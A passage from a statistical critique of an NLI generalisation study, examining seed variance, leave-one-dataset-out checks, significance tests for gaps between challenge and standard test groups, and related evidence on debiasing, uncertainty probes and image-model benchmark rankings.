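Uncertainty Sampling's average gain of 1.45 points on Challenge-OOD over five seeds was not statistically significant. Stacey and colleagues suspected that this was only because five runs were too few, so they trained the baseline and this strategy with 20 seeds each. The gain fell to 0.94 points but became significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise in fewer than 5% of repeats of the experiment if the strategy had no effect.

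The smaller gain, from 20 seeds, is the better estimate. Stacey and colleagues chose Uncertainty Sampling for the larger run because it had done best with five seeds, so some decline would be expected from regression to the mean. The standard deviations also account for the change in significance. If the scores on different test sets vary independently, the standard error of the challenge gain is about 0.68 points with five seeds and 0.34 with 20. The gain is therefore about 2.1 standard errors with five seeds, which is not quite enough to be significant with so few runs, and 2.7 with 20.

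The authors' diagnosis was therefore right, and it was cheap to check. The 40 fine-tuning runs would have cost roughly $200, at about $5 per model.

However, COPA-NLI accounts for 79% of the net gain across the six challenge sets (4.44 of 5.59 points). The average gain on the other five is 0.23 points, almost the same as the 0.25 with five seeds.

The COPA-NLI gain is probably not due to chance, because it is more than three times its standard error of about 1.3 points. Uncertainty Sampling appears to help this model on this test set in most repeats of the experiment. Running more seeds would make the estimate for COPA-NLI more precise, but it could not show that the method has the same effect on other challenge sets.

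### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A simple check for dependence on a single dataset is to remove each one in turn and recalculate the averages. Related test sets, such as the three rounds of ANLI, should leave together. These are the results for Uncertainty Sampling with 20 seeds:

| Dataset left out | Challenge gain | Standard gain | Challenge minus standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.93 | +0.11 | +0.83 |
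| ANLI, all rounds | +1.44 | +0.11 | +1.34 |
| COPA-NLI | +0.23 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| WANLI | +1.11 | +0.11 | +1.01 |
| INLI, both parts | +1.14 | +0.02 | +1.12 |
| MNLI, both sets | +0.93 | −0.20 | +1.13 |
| FEVER-NLI | +0.93 | +0.10 | +0.83 |
| SciTail | +0.93 | +0.43 | +0.51 |

The first row shows 0.93 instead of the published 0.94 because it uses unrounded averages.

Without COPA-NLI, most of the challenge gain and most of the contrast between the groups disappear. SciTail has a smaller effect in the same direction, because its loss of 1.17 points lowers the standard group's average despite gains on the other four sets. Excluding both datasets leaves the strategy with gains of 0.23 points on the challenge group and 0.43 on the standard group, the opposite of the published pattern.

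The results for models trained on MNLI are the best evidence that COPA-NLI does not explain the whole effect. For these models, the strategy's average gain of 1.42 points on the challenge sets comes from the three rounds of ANLI (2.08, 2.12 and 1.95 points) and INLI-I (2.38 points), while scores change by −0.06 on COPA-NLI and +0.03 on WANLI. Leaving out COPA-NLI raises the average gain to 1.71 points, and leaving out all three ANLI rounds lowers it to 0.78.

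These results come from five seeds, but they give Stacey and colleagues' claim some support. That support does not depend on COPA-NLI, which could hardly have contributed because these models score near chance on it. The two experiments disagree on where the benefit appears. With SNLI training and 20 seeds, the ANLI rounds gain an average of only 0.42 points and INLI-I loses 0.13.

The main result for synthetic data holds under the same check. Short & Simple Generation gains 3.66 points on the standard group with five seeds, and still gains between 2.30 and 5.31 points when any one dataset is removed. The gain from Long & Complex Generation on the challenge group does not hold, falling from 1.25 points to −0.02 when ANLI is removed.

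### Testing the difference between two gains

Stacey and colleagues conclude that the sampling methods help only on more challenging datasets. Across 20 seeds, Uncertainty Sampling produced a significant gain on Challenge-OOD and a non-significant one on Standard-OOD. These results are not enough to show that the two gains differ.

Suppose a method gains 1.0 point on hard sets and 0.6 on easy ones, each with a standard error of 0.4. The first gain is significant, at 2.5 standard errors from zero, but the second, at 1.5, is not. The gains differ by only 0.4 points, and if their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. The data are therefore quite compatible with the method helping both groups equally.

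To claim that a method helps more on hard sets, a researcher should test the gap directly. For Uncertainty Sampling with 20 seeds, the calculation is:

1. The challenge gain is 0.93 points, with a standard error of about 0.34.
2. The standard gain is 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.21.
3. The gap is 0.83 points before rounding, with a standard error of √(0.34² + 0.21²) = 0.40.

The table applies the same calculation to three strategies. The approximate 95% intervals assume that test sets vary independently between runs. The 20-seed row uses the five-seed standard deviations.

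| Strategy | Seeds | Challenge minus standard | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty Sampling | 5 | +0.79 | −1.1 to +2.7 |
| Uncertainty Sampling | 20 | +0.83 | 0.0 to +1.6 |
| Short & Simple Generation | 5 | −4.47 | −6.2 to −2.7 |
| Long & Complex Generation | 5 | −1.36 | −2.8 to +0.1 |

The gap for Short & Simple Generation is far too large for seed variation to explain, so simple synthetic data helps GPT-4o-mini more on the published standard group than on the published challenge group.

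For Uncertainty Sampling, five seeds are too few to separate the two gains, and with 20 seeds the result is borderline. The lower end of the interval is only 0.01 points, and the published standard deviations are rounded to the nearest tenth, so rounding alone could move it below zero. The interval may also be too narrow because it assumes the two gains are independent. A run whose model predicts entailment less readily would tend to score lower on INLI-I and perhaps higher on INLI-NLI, which are in opposite groups.

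Anyone with the scores from all 40 runs could avoid that assumption by subtracting each run's Standard-OOD average from its Challenge-OOD average, then comparing the 20 differences for the strategy with the 20 for the baseline. Those differences would already reflect any correlation between scores on the test sets.

Even a clearly significant gap would only show that the strategy helps more on the challenge group. The claim that it helps on hard sets but not on easy ones also requires evidence that the gain on the standard group is close to zero. That gain is 0.11 points, with an interval of roughly −0.3 to +0.5, which rules out a gain as large as 0.94 but not a modest one.

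### Resampling seeds, examples and datasets

Stacey and colleagues tested significance with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the results already collected. A researcher has to choose what to draw, and that choice determines how far the conclusion extends:

| What is resampled | What the result can generalise to |
|---|---|
| Seeds | New training runs, scored on the same test items |
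| Examples | New items from the same test sets, for the models already trained |
| Datasets | Other test sets of the same kind |

Stacey and colleagues describe the number of seeds as their sample size, so their significant result supports conclusions about new training runs on the same six challenge sets.

Resampling only one source of variation can make a result look too certain. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated BERT's pretraining with 25 seeds and developed a bootstrap that resamples seeds and test examples together. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to. The test covered 60 occupations. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132, which is not significant.

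If a strategy and its baseline share test items, each draw should use the same items for both. An item that is hard for both models then has little effect on the estimated gain. Sellam and colleagues recommend pairing seeds too when both models start from the same pretrained version.

Scores vary with the random seed and the choice of test examples, and the size of each effect depends on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation across runs of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples. Its runs were about equally good and differed mostly in which items they happened to get right, so a larger test set would remove most of the variation. For the larger model,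 the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Some of its runs really were better than others, so only more runs would help. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, in experiments on a newer language model, variation between training runs was roughly twice the error usually quoted for a finite test set.

Changing the fine-tuning seed also leaves the pretrained model unchanged. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) attributes 89.9% of the variance in one experiment to the pretraining seed. Customers cannot repeat GPT-4o-mini's pretraining, so 20 fine-tuning runs give evidence only about that model. Extending the claim requires results for Gemini or Command R.

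A claim about challenging datasets in general requires treating datasets as the unit of analysis, and the study has very few of them. If a bootstrap draws six sets with replacement from the challenge group, about a third of the draws will not contain COPA-NLI, because (5/6)⁶ is 0.33. The estimated gain will then depend mainly on how many times COPA-NLI appears. The mathematical result behind the bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues requires large samples at each level, and six sets are far too few.

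A permutation test is easier to interpret with so few sets. There are 462 ways to divide the eleven sets into a group of six and a group of five. With the 20-seed gains from Uncertainty Sampling, 102 of these divisions give the group of six a lead at least as large as the published one, and COPA-NLI is in the group of six in all 102. If the labels "challenge" and "standard" had nothing to do with the gains, a lead this large would appear about 22% of the time.

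That test still counts related sets separately. Merging them leaves three challenge datasets and four standard ones, and seven datasets can be divided into groups of those sizes in only 35 ways. Even if all three challenge datasets gained more than every standard one, the p-value could not fall below 1/35, or about 0.03. Adding a few independent challenge datasets would lower that limit, but running twenty more seeds would not.

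## Other studies in which the choice of test sets changed the ranking of methods

The regrouped results of Stacey and colleagues come from one study of one task. In research on shortcuts, uncertainty estimates and image recognition, the best method on one kind of test data has also sometimes done badly on another, though some rankings barely changed. Joe Stacey, the first author of the NLI study, co-wrote two of the studies below, so those two are not fully independent of it.

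### Removing one shortcut while another remains

Debiasing methods train a model to rely less on a known shortcut, such as word overlap between the premise and hypothesis. Researchers have mostly judged these methods by whether they raise scores on challenge sets. A higher score on HANS, for example, suggests that a model relies less on word overlap, but it may have switched to a shortcut that HANS does not test.

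Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, examined this possibility by planting two shortcuts in the same training data and debiasing against only one of them. They built six tasks, three with lists of numbers and three with English sentences. In one task, the premise might be "What the group hate most is the sickness". Replacing "sickness" with "illness" gives an entailment, and replacing it with an antonym gives a non-entailment. The shortcuts were:

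- **Targeted:** In some entailments "like" replaces "hate", and in some non-entailments "love" does.
- **Hidden:** Some pairs begin with "What we think" or "What we believe". The two openings match in entailments and differ in non-entailments.

The hidden shortcut represents the many quirks of real datasets that nobody has noticed yet. Ravichander and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with three debiasing methods: reweighting, which gives less weight to examples that can be classified correctly using the targeted shortcut; confidence regularisation, which makes the model less certain about those examples; and Product of Experts, described earlier.

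These results for the sickness and illness task are averaged over five seeds. The shortcut columns show how often the model's answer agrees with the shortcut, where 0.5 means the shortcut has no influence and 1 means the model always follows it.

| Training | Targeted shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy with neither shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.902 | 0.750 | 67.6% |
| Reweighting | 0.486 | 0.999 | 67.1% |
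| Product of Experts | 0.495 | 1.000 | 70.1% |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.418 | 0.825 | 66.6% |

A challenge set aimed at the targeted shortcut would make Product of Experts look best and ordinary training worst, while a set aimed at the hidden shortcut would reverse that order. On examples with neither shortcut, Product of Experts is ahead again, but by only 2.5 points, and no method gained more than that on any of the six tasks.

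Reweighting and Product of Experts increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent, but confidence regularisation increased reliance in only three tasks and reduced it in the other three.

In another experiment, they planted only the targeted shortcut. On an easy task, comparing the first numbers in two lists, reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. On the hardest tasks, which required factorisation or common sense, accuracy stayed near 50% with every method. Debiasing therefore seems to help when a model could learn the task but takes a shortcut instead. A model that cannot learn the task can only guess once the shortcut is removed.

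The best method also depended on the training data. Deleting the examples that contained the shortcut worked worst when most examples contained it, because little data remained.

These experiments show that a debiased model can switch from one shortcut to another, but not how often this happens in practice. Real datasets have more than two shortcuts, and the planted ones are unusually clean. Most of the experiments used BERT, although DeBERTa-large gave similar results. On real NLI data, the closest parallel is DeBERTa-large with Product of Experts, which scored higher on INLI-I but lower on the other challenge sets, perhaps because it answered "entailment" more often.

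Research on social bias in language models provides similar evidence. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four mitigation techniques to ten models and measured bias related to race, religion, gender and profession. The techniques sometimes reduced the bias they targeted, but they often increased another kind or made the model less coherent. Testing only for the targeted bias would have missed these effects.

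The groups used in training also matter. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* found that some ways of dividing people into groups gave worse results than no mitigation, and that sometimes the best way to improve fairness for one set of groups was to train with a different set. Similarly, a low average on the challenge sets does not prove that the best remedy is more training data resembling them.

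### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

Stacey and colleagues cite two studies with different findings on whether fine-tuning or in-context learning (few-shot prompting) generalises better. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) gave each approach 16 examples and found that fine-tuning did better out of distribution for larger models. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found fine-tuning less robust on reversals and other rule-based generalisations.

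In a reversal test, a model learns a fact in one direction and has to use it in the other. For example, it might learn that the mayor of an invented town is Ana Reyes, then have to say what job Ana Reyes holds. With in-context learning, the fact is in the prompt when the model answers, but a fine-tuned model has to retrieve it from its weights, where it may be tied to the original wording.

This difference could explain much of the disagreement. The solved examples in an NLI prompt show how the task works, but they don't contain the answer to the next item. In-context learning therefore has an advantage on reversals that it wouldn't have on most NLI test sets.

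The amount of fine-tuning data may matter too. A model can learn few of a dataset's quirks from 16 examples, but Stacey and colleagues used 10,000. Their results fit this explanation, because the Standard-OOD average fell as they added training data. Fine-tuning may improve generalisation when the sample is small and harm it when the sample is large, so the results of Mosbach and colleagues and of Stacey and colleagues could both be right.

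The comparisons also differ in what each approach received. Mosbach and colleagues gave both approaches the same number of examples. Stacey and colleagues did not, and only their prompts included worked reasoning.

The studies differ in several ways, so their results alone cannot show the cause. A more direct test would be to fine-tune one model on 16, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, compare each version with a prompt that has no worked reasoning, and score all of them on both reversals and NLI sets. The two approaches were nearly equal out of distribution in the 2026 study of formal languages, which suggests that the answer will vary with the task.

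### Rankings of uncertainty probes as the shift grows

Research on probes provides the clearest recent evidence that the ranking of methods changes with the size of a distribution shift. A probe is a small model trained on a language model's internal activations, often to predict whether that model's answer is correct. A good probe could warn users about unreliable answers.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They kept the test sets the same and changed the training data, always using 1,800 examples. The training data came from:

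1. The same dataset as the test.
2. Nine other datasets, covering both the same task and different ones.
3. One other dataset for the same task.
4. Several datasets for a different task.
5. One dataset for a different task.

This design uses the same test items in all five settings, so a lower score in one setting cannot be due to harder items, as it may be with Standard-OOD and Challenge-OOD.

The study scores each probe by putting the answers in order of uncertainty, removing the most uncertain ones step by step, and measuring the quality of those that remain. It then corrects for chance:

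score = (probe − random order) / (perfect order − random order)

Suppose the average quality of the remaining answers is 0.60 with a random order, 0.90 with a perfect order and 0.75 with the probe's order. The score is then (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse.

The table shows results for Llama on three question-answering sets with short answers. "Middle-layer" is SAPLMA, a simple probe that uses the model's middle layer. Uhead uses the model's attention, which measures how strongly the model links each word to earlier ones. HUQ-SATMD combines a probe with the probability the model gives its own answer. The last row uses that probability alone and needs no training.

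| Method | Same dataset | Nine others | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Uhead, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The study compares eleven trained methods. Uhead with two layers ties for first place when the training and test data come from the same dataset, but comes last in both settings with a different task. HUQ-SATMD goes from sixth to first when trained on nine other datasets, but drops to tenth when trained on one dataset for the same task. A paper that tested only one of these settings could therefore recommend or reject either method, depending on the setting.

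The middle-layer probe is more stable on Llama, where it ranks first in all but one setting. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues conclude that this simple approach gives the strongest results out of distribution, but their Gemma results support that conclusion less well. On Gemma, four different methods each rank first in at least one of the five settings, and the middle-layer probe does so in only one. The middle-layer probe averages 0.24 over the four shifted settings, calculated from the published scores, compared with 0.39 for SATRMD-MSP, a probe that takes the answer probability as one of its inputs.

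Answer probability, a baseline that needs no training, beats all but one method when the test data differ from the training data. The exception is HUQ-SATMD on Llama, which leads it by 0.02 when trained on nine other datasets. But the baseline works only on short answers. On three sets with longer answers, it scores −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues also propose a method that relies more on the answer probability as examples look less like the training data. On short answers, it scores at least 0.57 in every setting for Llama, largely because it stops using the probe when the shift is large. It does not work on long answers, where it scores close to zero under all four shifts.

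#### Near and far shifts

The five settings are ordered from the smallest intended shift to the largest, but performance does not always drop as the intended shift grows. For Llama, the middle-layer probe scores 0.26 after training on one dataset for the same task and 0.35 after training on several datasets for a different task. Variety in the training data may matter more here than matching the task. The study acknowledges that its degrees of shift mix several factors, including task, topic and answer length. The labels "near" and "far" can therefore be as hard to interpret as "standard" and "challenge".

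One comparison across six language models shows what a researcher could miss by testing only the near shift. A probe can read the average of the model's signals over the whole answer, or only the signal at the last token. The average scores were:

| Signal | Same dataset | Nine others | Several, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last token | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

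The two options perform equally well with nine other training datasets, but with a different task, averaging is better for all six models. The choice of layer has a similar effect, because middle and final layers give fairly close results on familiar data but very different results after a large shift.

Each of the main results comes from a single seed, so small differences between them should be treated with caution. In a check on three datasets, the middle-layer probe trained on a different task scored 0.30 with the original seed but averaged 0.22 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its lead over other probes may therefore be partly due to chance. Uhead's fall from 0.63 to −0.27 is much larger than this variation, but the study did not rerun Uhead with more seeds.

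#### What earlier probe papers tested

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues also reviewed 16 earlier papers on probes, three of which had no OOD tests. No two of the other 13 used the same combination of OOD datasets. The study distinguishes three types of shift: training on several mixed datasets, training on one dataset for the same task, and training only on different tasks. None of the 13 papers tested all three. According to the study's text, 54% tested only one, but a count from its table gives six of 13, or 46%.

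According to the same table, four of the six papers that tested one type of shift reported that their method beat every baseline out of distribution, compared with three of the seven that tested two types. There are too few papers to establish a pattern, but the counts fit the possibility raised in the study that some positive claims come from easier evaluations.

### How the scoring measure changes the result

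Researchers can also change a ranking without changing the test data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues mostly judged answers with AlignScore, which uses an NLI-trained model to check whether an answer agrees with a reference. They also tried GPT-5 as a judge. For long answers to medical questions, with training and test data from the same dataset, the middle-layer probe on Llama scored:

| Measure used to train the probe | Scored with AlignScore | Scored with GPT-5 |
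|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | −0.08 | 0.69 |

Training with GPT-5's judgements is either much better or useless, depending on which measure is used to judge correctness. One author compared 50 pairs of summaries, and GPT-5's judgements matched the human preferences somewhat better than AlignScore's did, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely, so this small check did not settle the matter for long answers.

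*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, reports a similar disagreement between measures. It compares ways of training a model to handle different wordings of the same instruction. Methods that add more wordings to the training data gave the highest average accuracy. Methods that resolve conflicts between the training updates from different wordings gave the most consistent answers to individual items across wordings, at least in fully fine-tuned models. The best method therefore depends on whether a developer values accuracy or consistency more.

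The thesis also reports that, on ANLI, over 70% of the variation in a model's results on individual items came from particular prompt wordings suiting particular items. A prompt that helps with one item may therefore hurt on another, and a researcher who uses a single prompt will not see this. Sadrieh also cites Mizrahi and colleagues, who tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompt could change which model ranked higher.

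### Image models on near and far versions of one dataset

Research on images is a useful comparison because several test sets share the same categories. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared twelve models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The models had the same architecture but had learned from unlabelled images in different ways. The researchers then trained a final layer on ImageNet labels so that each model could name the object in an image.

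The models were tested on the usual ImageNet validation set and five variants. ReaL has the same photographs with corrected labels, while v2 has new photographs collected in the same way. Rendition has images in different styles, Sketch has drawings without colour or texture, and Adversarial has natural photographs that most networks misclassify.

The table gives the accuracy of five of the models, in per cent, with their rank among the twelve in brackets.

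| Model | Validation | v2 | Rendition | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 (1) | 61.4 (1) | 18.9 (7) | 19.2 (8) |
| SwAV | 75.0 (2) | 61.3 (2) | 18.7 (8) | 19.3 (7) |
| MoCo | 74.4 (3) | 61.1 (3) | 24.4 (1) | 26.1 (1) |
| BYOL | 73.1 (6) | 59.7 (6) | 20.6 (2) | 21.4 (3) |
| SimCLR | 67.5 (10) | 52.8 (12) | 15.1 (12) | 15.2 (12) |

DINO leads MoCo by 0.7 points on the validation set but trails it by 6.9 on Sketch. This reversal does not appear on v2, where the top three models stay in the same order even though every model loses more than ten points.

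Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 meaning the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. The correlation with the validation set, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.97 for ReaL, 0.92 for v2, 0.77 for Adversarial, 0.62 for Sketch and 0.60 for Rendition. The correlation between Sketch and Rendition is 0.98.

Sketch and Rendition give nearly the same ranking, though neither agrees closely with the validation set. Both change how objects look but keep the categories. This supports grouping test sets by type of shift, because models' scores on one set can then predict their ranking on another set in the same group. It also means that adding Sketch to a benchmark that already has Rendition adds little information about which model is better.

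The Adversarial results show that rankings on very difficult sets can mislead. OBoW, which ranks seventh on the validation set, comes first on Adversarial with an accuracy of only 3.3%, while the other models score between 1.1% and 2.4%. The photographs are in the set because networks fail on them, so the scores greatly understate how well the models recognise ordinary objects, and a lead of about one point is weak evidence that one model is better overall.

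### Rankings that stay the same

Some rankings are much more stable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GLUE-X*, tested 21 language models on eight tasks, including NLI, with 15 out-of-distribution datasets. Among the 19 fine-tuned models with published average scores, ELECTRA-large came first both in distribution (89.18) and out of distribution (74.62), and GPT-2 came last in both. The rank correlation between the two averages, calculated from the published scores, is 0.95.

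Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in most cases, so a developer choosing among those 19 models could have relied on the in-distribution scores and lost little. They cite an image study by Wenzel and colleagues (2022) that found such a relationship across 172 datasets and about 31,000 networks, although its form depended heavily on the dataset. Teney and colleagues (2022) dispute how general the finding is, arguing that the choice of datasets affects the result.

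Averages over eight tasks can hide changes on individual tasks, and Yang and colleagues report that no model was clearly best on every task. Ranking models by their percentage drop from in-distribution performance, smallest drop first, also changes the order. T5-small is twelfth by OOD average but fifth by drop, while ELECTRA-base is eighth by average and fifteenth by drop. T5-small drops less partly because its in-distribution score was lower.

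Yang and colleagues argue that adversarial sets such as ANLI measure robustness and stability rather than generalisation, so they relied mainly on existing datasets from other sources, although they included HANS. On this view, a real reversal in the ranking of methods on a challenge set may still matter little to someone who wants to label ordinary text from a new source.

#### Comparing models and comparing training methods

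Some rankings are stable partly because the models' scores differ widely. The scores of the 19 models in GLUE-X span almost ten points in distribution and more than 13 out of distribution, and differences that large usually persist when the test set changes. Among the image models, the four that score below 68% on the validation set stay in the bottom four places on every variant, and none of them moves more than two places. The larger moves, of up to seven places, occur among the eight models that score between 70.0% and 75.1%.

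The NLI study contains both kinds of comparison. These rank correlations between Challenge-OOD and Standard-OOD are calculated from the averages that Stacey and colleagues published:

| What is being ranked | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models, including the three encoders | 6 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini's baseline and eight training strategies | 9 | −0.43 |

Models that do well on the standard group tend to do well on the challenge group, but for training strategies the correlation between the two groups is, if anything, negative. Moving INLI-I to the standard group changes this correlation to 0.12, so even its sign depends on the grouping. With only nine entries, neither value is clearly different from zero.

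The training strategies' Challenge-OOD averages span only 2.64 points, compared with 23.91 for the six models, so one unusual test set or a few unlucky seeds can change their ranking. A researcher choosing between an encoder and a newer language model can probably trust the ranking from either group of test sets, but one choosing between two ways of selecting 1,500 training examples needs results on the kind of data the model will be used on.
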